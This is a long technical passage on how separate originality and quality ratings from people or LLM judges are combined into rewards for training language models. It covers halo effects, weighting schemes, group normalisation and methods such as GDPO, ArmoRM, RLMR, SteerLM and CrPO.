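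Suppose every judge gives extra originality points to fluent prose. Separate calls don't remove this bias, because each call includes the same fluent essay. CorrGap can detect the bias by comparing the judges' scores with people's. Residual halo would largely miss it, because the statistical model would count a boost shared by all the judges as part of the essay's overall standard.

Written reasoning could also affect how independent the scores are. The essay judges were limited to 100 tokens and returned only their scores, so each score closely followed the last. Li and Chaturvedi's joint prompt asked for an analysis before every score, which may have given the judge something to rely on besides its previous score. No experiment has varied both the reasoning and the number of calls while measuring halo.

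*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) did vary both, but measured agreement with people instead. Twelve judges compared pairs of responses on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The measure of agreement was macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to the three possible verdicts (first response, second response or tie). Separate calls lowered macro-F1 by an average of 0.2 points when the judges gave only verdicts, and by 3.0 points when they also explained them. Explanations from separate calls were about twice as long but matched people's preferences slightly less often.

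Separate calls may still reduce halo, despite these results. People's preferred response changed from one criterion to another in only 10% of the 2,205 comparisons. Halo is most harmful in those comparisons, but an average over all of them mostly reflects the other 90%. *PRIMEAPE* does suggest that separate calls can reduce accuracy somewhat.

Two other studies also had mixed results. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests judges that can process images, found that scoring all the criteria together clearly hurt GPT-4o's performance but affected other models unevenly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM judges with cheaper classifiers on nine sets of texts. Its main conclusions about accuracy were the same whether the LLM judges scored the criteria one at a time or all together. Scoring them separately cost roughly 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, far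 less than the number of extra calls would suggest.

A developer can measure what separate calls achieve for originality by using planted answers like those proposed earlier for human raters. The judge would score the same explanations of the salty sea in clumsy and clear prose, once with all the criteria together and once for originality alone. Its average originality scores might be:

| How the judge scores originality | Clumsy prose | Clear prose | Difference |
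|---|---|---|---|
| With the other criteria | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Alone | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.5 |

In these invented figures, asking for originality in a separate call removes 0.3 points of the effect of clear prose. The other 0.5 points remain because they come from the judge's reading of the answer itself.

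## Combining separate ratings into one reward

Once people or LLM judges have scored originality and quality separately, a developer still has to combine the scores. PPO and GRPO require a single reward for each answer, and DPO requires a label showing which of two answers is preferred. Most developers add the scores with fixed weights, as in LaMDA's ranking rule, which gave sensibleness triple weight. A property's actual influence on the total can be very different from what its weight suggests.

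### A reward model with several outputs

An ordinary reward model has one output. Wang and colleagues gave their HelpSteer2 reward models five, one per attribute. A final layer converts the language model's internal representation of the end of the response into five numbers, and training reduces the squared difference between each number and the raters' score. The combined reward is

R = sum over attributes of w_k × r_k

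where r_k is the predicted score for attribute k and w_k is its weight.

The squared-error loss makes scores comparable across prompts, which Bradley-Terry scores are not. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt would not change the choices a Bradley-Terry model predicts, so its scores can only be compared within a prompt. In a regression model, an originality score of 3 should mean the same for a poem as for a recipe, which is necessary for rules such as "originality must be at least 2".

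The team used these weights:

| Attribute | 70B model, evaluation | 340B model, evaluation | 70B model, training a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 | Not used |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | −0.33 | Not used |

(The paper prints the larger model's helpfulness weight as "0, 3", apparently a slip for 0.3.)

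Wang and colleagues searched for the weights that best separated preferred from rejected responses in RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 such comparisons. They then reported the models' accuracy on the same benchmark as 88.8% for the smaller and 92.0% for the larger. Because the search fitted only five weights to nearly 3,000 comparisons, it probably inflated these figures only slightly. But the weight of each attribute also depends on RewardBench's labels, and the benchmark's main categories are chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. If the models had a sixth output for originality, the same search could easily give it a weight near zero, because originality rarely determines which answer to a maths problem is better.

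The negative weight on verbosity penalises length. If two answers match on the other four attributes, each extra point of verbosity lowers the smaller model's reward by 0.40, as much as losing half a point of correctness would. A longer answer can still score higher. If it gains one point for helpfulness and one for verbosity, its reward rises by 0.25. The penalty offsets the tendency of reward models to favour length for its own sake, and it is possible only because raters scored verbosity separately.

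Small changes in the weights given to each rating can have a large effect on training. For one round of DPO, the team's model wrote ten answers to each of 20,000 prompts. For each prompt, the answer with the highest combined score became the preferred one, and the answer with the lowest became the rejected one. With different weights, a different answer would have scored highest for some prompts, and the model would have learned to imitate that answer instead.

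### Differences in spread

Suppose originality and quality both have a weight of 1, but the standard deviation is 0.4 for originality scores and 1.0 for quality scores. An answer one standard deviation above average in originality gains 0.4 points, while one equally far above average in quality gains a full point. Originality therefore counts 0.4 times as much as quality and would need a weight of 2.5 to count equally.

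Multiplying each HelpSteer2 weight by the standard deviation of the raters' scores gives a rough estimate of its effective weight:

| Attribute | Weight, 70B model | Standard deviation | Weight × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 1.27 | 0.83 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 1.27 | 1.02 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | 0.76 | −0.30 |

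Coherence has more than half the weight of correctness but less than a third of its influence. This estimate of influence is rough because a model's predictions usually vary less than the ratings it learned from. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting music into computer programs, describes the same problem in reinforcement learning, where the components with the largest variance can dominate the reward whatever the developer intended.

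Dividing each score by its standard deviation before adding them makes the weights comparable. This is sensible if scores bunch together because raters avoid the ends of the scale. If they bunch because the answers are about equally original, dividing mostly enlarges random error. In HANNA, about 72% of the variation in the surprise scores was error even after averaging three raters' scores, and a larger weight would amplify that error along with any real differences.

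The developer also has to measure how much scores vary among answers to the same prompt. GRPO compares these answers with each other, so only the differences between them affect training. Originality scores might vary widely across a dataset because stories score higher than factual answers, yet hardly vary among ten answers to one question.

### Halo effects and correlated scores

A halo effect shifts the weights even when the spreads are equal. If raters report novelty as N + hQ, as in the earlier model, the reward becomes

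w_n(N + hQ) + w_q Q = w_n N + (w_q + h w_n)Q

Quality then has an effective weight of w_q + h w_n. If both weights are 1 and h is 0.5, quality counts one and a half times as much as novelty. In the salty sea example, the stock answer (N = −1, Q = 1) and the bank account comparison (N = 1, Q = −1) should tie at equal weights, but with this halo the stock answer scores 0.5 and the bank account comparison scores −0.5.

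Lowering the weight on quality works better than raising the weight on novelty, which also raises the effective weight of quality. As long as w_q isn't negative, novelty can count at most 1/h times as much as quality. That limit is 2 when h is 0.5, and when h is 1, novelty can't outweigh quality. If h is 0.5, weights of 1 for novelty and 0.5 for quality give the two equal influence.

Quality scores can be biased too. If raters mark down unfamiliar answers and report quality as Q + kN, with k negative, novelty's effective weight falls to w_n + k w_q. When h is 0.5 and k is −0.5, setting both weights to 1 makes quality count three times as much as novelty (1.5 against 0.5). The correlation between the scores does not reveal this imbalance.

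When scores correlate, people disagree about what a weight should mean. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) distinguish three readings in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*. In the simplest, a weight is the value of one more point on a score, and correlation needs no correction. In the second, it applies to the part of each score that the others don't share. In the third, it sets how strongly the total should vary with each score. The team adopts the second reading and "whitens" the scores, replacing them with uncorrelated versions that stay as close as possible to the originals.

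Whitening can reverse a reward. For two scores with weights a and b, where a is larger, the score with the smaller weight starts to count negatively once the correlation exceeds

2ab / (a² + b²)

With weights of 1 for quality and 0.5 for originality, the limit on the correlation is 0.80. In the halo model, the correlation exceeds this limit when h is above 1.33, and whitening would then train the policy to be less original. Olaleye and colleagues saw such a reversal in a maths experiment with weights of 1 for a correct answer and 0.3 for a correct answer in the required format. The two rewards correlated at about 0.98 early in training. The average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising, because the policy learned to give correct answers in the wrong format.

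In the experiments on calling software tools, whitening did not improve accuracy on new prompts. With three rewards it scored 0.438, compared with 0.446 for an existing method, and with four rewards it was about 0.03 lower. Like the subtraction method, whitening can't distinguish a halo effect from a real relationship between the traits being rated.

### Answers that no weighted sum will choose

A weighted sum has a further limitation that no choice of weights can fix. Suppose three answers have these scores:

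| Answer | Originality | Quality | Sum, equal weights of 0.5 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original but poor | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Good but ordinary | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Moderate on both | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

If one answer scores 0.9 for originality and 0.1 for quality, a second scores 0.1 and 0.9, and a third scores 0.45 on both, no weighted sum will rank the third answer highest. With weight w on originality and 1 − w on quality, the first answer totals 0.1 + 0.8w and the second 0.9 − 0.8w. These totals average 0.5, so at least one of them is always 0.5 or more, while the third answer totals 0.45 at any weight. Even with 0.55 on both scores, the third answer would have the highest total only if w lay between about 0.44 and 0.56. A policy trained on a weighted sum may therefore drift towards answers that score high on one measure and low on the other,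 and a small change in w can switch which measure it favours.

The third answer has the highest product of quality and originality. It is also chosen by a threshold rule that requires a quality of at least 0.4 and then takes the most original answer left. Whether it is the right choice depends on the use. Someone brainstorming names for a café may prefer the strange first answer, since a bad suggestion does no harm.

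With a product, a small gain in either rating raises the reward by that gain times the other rating, so the weights change from answer to answer. Raising quality by 0.1 would add 0.10 to the reward for the bank account comparison, which has an originality of 1 and a quality of 0.5, but only 0.05 for an answer with those scores reversed. The policy is therefore pushed hardest to improve whichever property is weaker. Products also don't work with standardised scores, because these can be negative. An answer one standard deviation below average on both would get −1 × −1 = 1, the same as an answer one standard deviation above average on both.

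Developers have used thresholds for safety in particular. Olaleye and colleagues mention that Meta used a threshold rule instead of a weighted sum to combine separate helpfulness and safety models for Llama 2. For originality, the rule could be that an answer earns originality points only if it scores at least 3 out of 4 for correctness. The bank account comparison scored 2, so it would earn none until someone removed the false claim. This works like LaMDA's gate, but the developer applies it after collecting every score.

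Thresholds can also help when one property is much easier to improve than another. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. The model quickly learned to be brief but lost some accuracy. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often it exceeded the limit, and only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect. The researchers then gave the length reward only to correct answers. With their own training method, accuracy on problems from AIME, a US maths competition, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

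It is probably easier for a model to sound unusual than to be right in an unusual way. If so, lowering the weight on originality might not stop a policy from optimizing for it, and making the originality reward conditional on quality would be safer. None of these experiments tested such a conditional reward with originality scores.

### Normalising each score within a group

Standard GRPO first adds each answer's rewards, then subtracts the group's average from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation. Liu and colleagues point out that this can hide differences in the rewards. Suppose the policy writes two answers, and a checker can give each one point for quality and one for originality. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO turns them into −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the results are the same, even though the better answer now passes both checks.

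Their method, GDPO, standardises each reward within the group before adding:

training signal = sum over attributes of w_k × (score − group average) / group standard deviation

It then rescales the totals across the whole training batch. Before this rescaling, the totals in the second case are −1.41 and 1.41, twice the size of those in the first.

GDPO doesn't solve every case its inventors say it does. Suppose three answers score 1, 1 and 0 for quality and 0, 0 and 1 for originality. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives no training signal. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO gives a non-zero signal for such a group, but with equal weights it gives none, because each answer's two non-zero standardised scores are exact opposites and cancel. A developer who weights originality and quality equally in effect treats these three answers as equally good.

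*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on describing images, proves that GRPO's signal depends only on the weighted total, while standardising each reward separately distinguishes between different trade-offs. This isn't always an advantage, because two answers with the same total should get the same signal if the developer has chosen the weights carefully. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO still weights the rewards implicitly, so conflicting preferences still pull the policy in different directions.

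Standardising can turn noise into a strong signal. Suppose four answers to a factual question are equally ordinary, but a slightly erratic judge gives them originality scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7 out of 4. Four short stories get 0, 0, 0 and 4. After standardisation, both groups have scores of −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5. Olaleye and colleagues suspect that GDPO wastes some of its training on tiny differences in length for this reason. A developer could reduce the problem by dividing by the group's standard deviation or a fixed minimum, whichever is larger.

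The results so far are mixed. Liu and colleagues report that GDPO raised a small model's average accuracy at calling software tools from 30.2% to 32.8%. Olaleye and colleagues used a different test and smaller batches, and found GDPO ahead of GRPO with three rewards (0.446 against 0.397) but level or slightly behind with two and four.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed weights give originality the same importance in a poem as in an answer about tax. On a scale from 0 to 1, the stock answer about the sea scores 1 for correctness and 0.25 for originality, and the bank account comparison scores 0.5 and 1. If the weight is w on originality and 1 − w on correctness, the bank account comparison gets the higher reward only when w is above 0.4. A developer might want w to be 0.1 when a student asks why the sea is salty, and 0.6 when a teacher asks for an explanation the class won't have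 heard before.

ArmoRM, the reward model described by Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, chooses weights for each prompt. Its team built it in stages:

1. They trained 19 outputs on ratings from eight datasets, after converting every scale to run from 0 to 1. Where a dataset had no rating for an attribute, they left it out of the loss.
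2. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, choosing the multiple so that the result no longer correlated with verbosity.
3. They added a small network, the gate, that takes only the prompt as input and produces 19 weights. The weights can't be negative and add up to 1.
4. They trained the gate on overall preferences from ten datasets, using the Bradley-Terry loss and leaving the 19 outputs fixed.

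The verbosity correction is needed because most of the scores rose with length and the gate can't cancel this with a negative weight. A developer could try the same correction on an originality score that rises with length, although some original answers may need the extra words.

ArmoRM has 8 billion parameters and scored 89.0 on RewardBench. The single-output model it was built from scored 83.6, and the 340-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model scored 89.3. The paper includes no version with fixed weights, so the gate's contribution can't be separated from that of the 19 outputs. The 19 attributes include helpfulness, honesty, safety and code readability, but not originality, so the gate can't give originality more weight when a prompt asks for an original poem.

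*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed list of attributes with a reward model that writes its own criteria for each request and then judges which of two texts meets them better. The criteria could include originality when a request requires it, but the developer no longer sets a weight that anyone can inspect.

### A learned combination of ten judges

Sprejer and colleagues let a model learn how to combine the scores from their ten judges, one of which rated creativity. They tried two kinds of model. One adds up a separate curve for each judge, so that creativity could help up to a point and then do harm. The other is a small neural network, which can also let one score change the effect of another. The task was to predict the ratings of simulated people on 2,000 responses, and the measure was R², the share of variation in the ratings that the predictions explain:

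| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Plain average of ten judges | 0.498 |
| Linear regression | 0.544 |
| Separate curves | 0.575 |
| Small neural network | 0.578 |

Learning clearly helped, but the two flexible models improved on linear regression's R² by only about 0.03. Changing the prediction target made a bigger difference. Each response was normally rated by one of 14 characters, chosen at random. Predicting the average of all 14 ratings instead raised R² to about 0.69. Much of the error in predicting single ratings therefore came from differences between the characters, which no formula for combining judges could predict.

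The creativity judge had more influence than one might expect. The judges for truthfulness, instruction-following, clarity, conciseness and logical consistency had the most influence, and the paper calls creativity and helpfulness "close seconds". The judges for honesty, harmlessness and depth of explanation had the least.

This ranking is weak evidence that creativity matters much to the overall rating. The researchers measured each judge's influence as 1 minus the p-value of its curve, which reflects confidence that the judge has some effect, not the size of that effect. With enough data, even a tiny effect would score close to 1. The measure also doesn't distinguish positive from negative effects, so a judge whose high scores lowered the predicted rating could rank just as high. The creativity prompt mixed originality with quality, so the creativity judge's influence may have come partly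 from quality.

### Changing the penalty within each group

Creative writing tasks often have firm requirements, such as a word limit or a set opening line. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines two signals for such tasks. A reward model trained on 200,000 human comparisons gives each text one score for writing quality, which covers expression, emotional depth, originality, coherence and style. A second language model turns the prompt into a checklist, and a text passes only if it meets every item.

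RLMR doesn't give the checklist a fixed weight. It subtracts a penalty from every text that fails, and makes the penalty just large enough to put all of them below the group's average by a chosen margin. If k of the n texts fail, the smallest such penalty is

penalty = (n × best failing score + n × margin − sum of all scores) / (n − k)

In one of the paper's examples, the task is an advertising slogan of at most 15 words that starts with "X". One slogan obeys the rules and scores 8.9, and another breaks them and scores 9.0. With a margin of 1, the penalty is (18 + 2 − 17.9) / 1 = 2.1. The second slogan drops to 6.9, below the new average of 7.9, so GRPO discourages it. If its original score had been 7.0, a penalty of 0.1 would have been enough.

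The formula fails if every text breaks the rules, because n − k is then zero. The team discards such groups, along with those in which all the scores are very high or very low, and samples new prompts instead.

For comparison, Liao and colleagues trained models on the writing score alone, on the checklist alone, and on the average of the two after scaling both from 0 to 1. WritingBench uses a language model to mark writing. WriteEval, which the team built, counts how often another model prefers the output to a reference answer chosen by experts. ComplexBench and IFEval test whether a model follows instructions. The results for Qwen2.5-32B were:

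| Training reward | WritingBench | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 3.93% | 74.78% | 83.36% |
| Writing score only | 7.05 | 7.95% | 68.42% | 80.41% |
| Checklist only | 5.73 | 1.24% | 83.94% | 82.77% |
| Equal fixed weights | 7.13 | 6.40% | 73.91% | 84.04% |
| RLMR without the filter | 7.34 | 9.31% | 77.83% | 87.14% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.56% | 79.04% | 86.65% |

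RLMR beat equal fixed weights on all four tests. On IFEval, it scored 86.65%, compared with 83.36% for the original model, and led fixed weights by 2.6 percentage points. On WritingBench, it led fixed weights by 0.80 points, but by only 0.21 without the filter that discards uninformative groups. The penalty rule therefore seems to account for the better instruction-following, and the filter for most of the better writing. With three other models, RLMR also led on every test except ComplexBench for a small DeepSeek model.

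The fixed-weight method was tested only with an even split. Liao and colleagues argue that a good fixed weight is hard to find because one signal is continuous and the other is pass or fail, which is another case of the spread problem. But trying several weights might have narrowed the gap.

The paper's abstract also reports a 72.75% win rate in comparisons by experts, as does the version published at the AAAI conference (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In the main results, on 200 writing tasks, RLMR won outright in 45.5% of comparisons with the model trained on the writing score alone, and in 33.5% of comparisons with the model that used fixed weights. Experts could also declare a tie, so RLMR could win less than half the time without losing more often than it won. The 72.75% equals 45.5% plus half of the remaining 54.5%. If it was calculated that way, it counts every comparison that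 RLMR didn't win as a tie, and it doesn't measure RLMR's advantage over fixed weights.

RLMR has no separate originality score, so these results concern writing quality and rule-following in general. A developer could use the same rule with correctness as the checklist and originality as part of the score. Originality could then never make up for a false claim, which would suit an encyclopedia better than a brainstorming tool.

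### Who should set the weight on originality

One option is to fit the weights to people's overall preferences, as ArmoRM's gate does. This automatically corrects for differences in spread and for halo effects in the ratings. Suppose people choose answers according to Q + aN, where Q is quality and N is novelty, and the novelty ratings are N + hQ. The best-fitting weights are then a for the novelty rating and 1 − ah for the quality rating, which cancels out the extra quality in the novelty rating.

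But fitting the weights to preferences also reproduces any bias in those preferences. Suppose originality is worth 0.5 to readers in the long run, but raters' liking for familiar text subtracts 0.4. Their choices then follow Q + 0.1N, and the fitted weight on novelty is 0.1. More data of this kind can't distinguish raters who care little about originality from raters who value it but are put off by unfamiliar wording. If the bias were 0.6, the best-fitting weight would be −0.1, and a gate that doesn't allow negative weights would set it to zero. The model would still predict originality, but that score would have no effect on the reward. ArmoRM's gate was trained partly on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, two of the datasets in which more predictable responses tended to win.

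Fitting the weights can therefore restore the bias that separate ratings were meant to remove. Fitting is still better than using a single label, because the developer can see the novelty weight and change it. If h is 0.5, raising the novelty weight from 0.1 to 0.5 raises quality's effective weight by 0.2, so the developer should lower the quality weight by 0.2.

To choose the new weight, the developer needs more than people's quick choices between answers as evidence of what they want. Asking people how much they value creativity is unreliable, as PRISM's survey showed. Showing them pairs of answers whose ranking depends on the weight may be more informative. If someone prefers the bank account comparison to the stock answer, despite the comparison's error, that implies a weight above 0.4 for that prompt. The same raters could compare the pairs again after reading twenty textbook explanations,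 when familiar answers may appeal to them less.

Different users would still choose different weights. The PRISM participant who wanted no creativity unless they asked for it would set the default weight on creativity to zero, which would suit a novelist poorly. Developers can keep the separate scores and apply the weights per request, as LaMDA did when ranking its candidate replies. A policy trained on one combined reward has the developer's weights built in, so changing them means training it again.

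## Training a model on separate novelty and quality signals

A developer can combine separate novelty and quality scores into a single reward, give them to the model as instructions it learns to follow, or use them to weight some preference pairs more heavily than others. These methods differ in how much the raters' judgments of originality influence the trained model.

### Writing to requested scores

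SteerLM, the method that Wang and colleagues used to train a model on HelpSteer, lets a developer choose the attribute scores after training. It works by imitation and needs no reward:

1. One model learns from human ratings to predict a response's attribute scores.
2. That model scores every response in a training set.
3. The language model receives each prompt together with the response's scores, and learns to write that response.
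4. The trained model can then write new responses to serve as further training data. Wang and colleagues skipped this step because it brought little improvement.

To use the finished model, the developer adds the desired scores to the prompt. In principle, the same model could give the stock answer about the salty sea when asked for a creativity score of 1, and something like the bank account comparison when asked for a 4.

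Wang and colleagues trained their score predictor on nine attributes. Five came from HelpSteer, and the other four (quality, creativity, humour and toxicity) came from Open Assistant, where volunteers had rated the replies. The team then trained the main model to imitate Open Assistant replies with scores for these attributes attached. By default, they told the model to avoid creativity, humour and toxicity by setting those scores to 0, and requested a 4 for every other attribute.

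A request for a creativity score of 0 asks for a less creative reply than usual, since Open Assistant's replies averaged 1.58, about one and a half standard deviations higher. Creativity and quality scores also rose together slightly, with a correlation of 0.34. If that relationship is roughly linear, a reply with full marks for quality would typically score about 2.1 for creativity. The model may therefore have seen few examples that combine a quality of 4 with a creativity of 0. Requesting a creativity of about 2 would come closer to asking for a good reply regardless of how creative it is.

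Even if the ratings contain a halo effect, conditioning on both scores lets a developer ask for more novelty by raising the requested novelty and holding quality fixed. Suppose again that raters report novelty as N + hQ, with h at 0.5, and that the developer requests a quality of 1. Reported novelty scores of 1 and 2 then correspond to true novelty of 0.5 and 1.5, because the halo adds 0.5 to both. To test whether a model follows such requests, a developer could raise the creativity setting from 0 to 4, leave the other settings alone, and have people rate the answers for originality and quality.

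### Making some preference pairs count more

Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, keep ordinary preference pairs and use novelty and quality signals to weight them. Their method, CrPO, modifies DPO, which trains on each pair with the loss

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(new(w) / old(w)) − log(new(l) / old(l)) ] )

Here w is the preferred response, l is the rejected one, and old and new are a response's probabilities before and after training. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns the gap into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. At the start of training both ratios are 1, so the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With β at 1, if the preferred response becomes twice as likely and the rejected response becomes half as likely, the loss falls to 0.22.

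An earlier variant by Chung and colleagues, Diversified DPO, multiplies each pair's loss by a diversity score for the preferred response. CrPO multiplies it by a weighted sum of four scores:

weight = λd × diversity + λn × novelty + λs × surprise + λq × quality

The developer chooses the four λ values. Setting λd to 1 and the rest to 0 gives Diversified DPO. Software calculates all four scores from the preferred response, then rescales each to run from 0 to 1:

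| Signal | How CrPO calculates it |
|---|---|
| Diversity | Average difference in meaning between this response and the other preferred responses to the prompt |
| Novelty | How far the average distance in meaning between the response's own words differs from the usual figure for that prompt |
| Surprise | How improbable the response is according to the language model Gemma 2 27B |
| Quality | The score from an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-27B |

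The diversity score is closest to originality as defined here, because it compares a response with others to the same prompt. The novelty score is a less direct measure. An answer that mixes words about the sea with words about banking would probably have an unusually large distance between its words, and so a high novelty score. But a text whose words are unusually closely related can score just as high, because the formula takes the absolute difference from the usual distance. If the usual distance is 0.70, texts at 0.60 and 0.80 get the same novelty score. The surprise score has the weakness noted earlier for log-probability, since muddled text is improbable too.

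### Why the weights cannot change the winner

The weights decide how much the model learns from a pair, while the label still decides what it learns. Suppose the preferred responses in two pairs have these scores, and each signal in use has a λ of 1:

| Pair | Novelty | Quality | Weight with novelty alone | Weight with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

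Pair A counts 4.5 times as much as pair B with novelty alone, but only 1.3 times as much with both novelty and quality. In both cases, training makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

If raters prefer the stock answer about the sea to the bank account comparison, the stock answer's low novelty score gives the pair less weight in training. The model still learns to favour the stock answer slightly. The weight doesn't depend on the rejected response's scores, so it would be just as low if raters had preferred the stock answer to another cliché. To teach the model to favour the bank account comparison, the developer would have to label that response as the preferred one.

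CrPO therefore needs enough pairs in which the preferred response is also the more original one. If raters tend to prefer familiar text, weighting can reduce the damage but can't reverse it. Ismayilzada and colleagues used labels based on creativity ratings, which are a better starting point.

### The MuCE ratings

The team assembled MuCE, a dataset of over 200,000 human responses to psychologists' creativity tasks, by asking researchers for data and searching a public archive. The tasks include unusual uses for objects, metaphors, stories and scientific hypotheses. Between 2 and 75 people rated each response for creativity. An algorithm then selected the raters in each source dataset whose scores were most reliable together, and the team converted the results to a scale from 10 to 50.

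The team built preference pairs from English responses on which all the raters agreed, excluding those that scored below 20. They paired responses to the same prompt, requiring a score margin of 5 points, and treated the higher-scoring one as preferred. This produced 42,058 pairs from 142 prompts. The largest task, imagining the consequences of unlikely events, supplied about a quarter of the pairs, and stories supplied under 4%.

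Requiring full agreement poses the same risk to unusual responses as HelpSteer2's filter, and Ismayilzada and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement may hide real differences of opinion.

People gave each MuCE response a single creativity rating, and software calculated the separate signals used in CrPO. CrPO therefore can't show what a model would learn if people had scored originality and quality separately. The creativity ratings already mix the two, in proportions that probably vary by task, as they did in the studies of unusual uses and city proposals.

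### What CrPO changed

The researchers applied CrPO to two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They first fine-tuned each model on 5,275 highly rated MuCE responses, then trained it on the preference pairs. For comparison, they trained other versions with ordinary DPO. The main test used six new prompts from tasks used in training and nine prompts from two tasks absent from training (poems and sentence completion).

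Each single-signal model scored highest on its own signal. For example, the novelty-weighted model produced the most novel text, as measured by the formula used to weight its training pairs. This confirms that the weighting works as designed, but it doesn't show that readers would notice the difference. A model trained with ordinary DPO on the creativity labels already outscored GPT-4o and the other commercial models on these measures, so the labels accounted for part of the improvement.

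Adding the quality signal raised quality scores but lowered scores on the other targeted signal, possibly because the model learns less from its most novel examples once quality also counts. In the two example pairs, adding quality reduces the share of the total weight given to pair A, the more novel pair, from 82% to 57%.

The quality score in this test is not independent of creativity, because it comes from a reward model that the team trained on the MuCE preference pairs, which were based on creativity ratings. A high score means that people would probably have called the response creative. It doesn't show that the response was correct, clear or useful, so the claim that CrPO increases novelty with little loss of quality is weaker than it sounds.

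Ismayilzada and colleagues also varied the λ values from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.5 and averaged three training runs for each setting. A value of 0.5 gave the largest gain for most signals, while 1.0 was best for quality. Higher values added little or slightly lowered the scores.

It is hard to tell from these results how much weight novelty should get. When novelty is the only signal, raising λn from 0.5 to 2 multiplies every pair's loss by four, so pair A still counts 4.5 times as much as pair B. If the team tested each signal by itself, they were mainly varying how strongly the whole dataset affected the model. To test the signals' relative importance, they would need to vary one λ while keeping another signal in use.

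### People's choices and NoveltyBench

In the human evaluation, participants chose the more creative of two sentence endings without knowing that a language model had written them. The 320 comparisons covered four prompts, four baselines and five versions of CrPO. The version trained on novelty, diversity and surprise signals beat every baseline, and it beat the original Llama model by a wide margin. The version that also included quality did slightly worse.

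If the 320 comparisons were split evenly, each pairing of a baseline with a CrPO version had only 16, and a win rate based on 16 comparisons has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The small difference between the two CrPO versions could easily be due to chance.

The researchers asked participants to focus on how "original, unique, and innovative" each idea felt, so nobody judged whether the endings were good in other ways. They had also picked each model's four best responses per prompt by adding up the automatic scores for novelty, diversity, surprise and quality, the signals used in CrPO, so an average response might fare differently.

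NoveltyBench, an outside benchmark, asks a model for ten answers to each of 100 prompts, such as a request for a riddle or the name of an African capital. A classifier groups answers so similar that a user who had seen one would gain little from another, and the novelty score is the number of groups. The CrPO models had the highest novelty scores on the leaderboard at the time. But like semantic entropy, this score measures how varied one model's answers are, not how original each one is.

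The benchmark's quality score also depends on variety. It assumes that a user reads the answers in order and has an 80% chance of asking for another after each one, and it gives no credit for an answer that repeats an earlier group:

quality = (1 − p) / (1 − p^10) × sum over answers of p^(i − 1) × (1 if new, 0 if repeated) × usefulness

With p at 0.8, a model that gives the same excellent answer ten times scores 22% of what it would score with ten different answers of equal quality. The usefulness scores come from the same Skywork reward model that supplied CrPO's quality signal.

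On this measure, the model that had only imitated highly rated MuCE responses scored somewhat higher than the CrPO models, but in the main test it had the lowest quality of all. Both the prompts and the definition of quality differed between the tests, so a developer who looked at only one could reach the wrong conclusion about how CrPO affects quality.

### More unsafe outputs

Ismayilzada and colleagues noticed that CrPO models were more likely to produce unsafe or toxic responses, even to prompts that didn't ask for them. They based this on reading outputs and did not measure a rate. They advise against using the models where safety matters and recommend releasing them only under a licence agreement.

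The data is one likely cause, because MuCE includes tests of "malevolent creativity", in which people invent ways to harm or deceive others. These tests supplied 424 of the preference pairs, about 1%, and the preferred response in each was the more creative way to cause harm or deceive. Training on novelty could also contribute, because most assistants are trained to give similar, cautious answers to risky questions, and a harmful answer would look unusual by comparison. Removing the 424 pairs and training again would help distinguish the two explanations.

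### A rubric with sixteen criteria

In reinforcement learning, the scores judge the model's own new answers, so they can encourage originality that no stored response contains. Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, used this approach to train Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to write long stories. For each prompt the model wrote several stories, and Gemini 3 Flash scored every story on 16 criteria, with short quotations as evidence:

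| Strength | Points added, up to | Weakness | Points deducted, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot, pacing and ending | 20 | Incoherence | 20 |
| Scenes and setting | 20 | Drift and padding | 20 |
| Use of the prompt | 15 | Overwrought language | 20 |
| Characters | 15 | Breaking the prompt's rules | 15 |
| Distinctive voice | 15 | Generic language | 15 |
| Theme and emotion | 15 | Summary instead of scenes | 15 |
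| | | Over-explanation | 15 |
| | | Weak dialogue | 15 |
| | | Predictability and cliché | 8 |
| | | Mechanical errors | 8 |

The judge can add or deduct up to 8 points for merits or faults that the list misses. Rajendhran and colleagues then divide the total by 108, the highest possible score.

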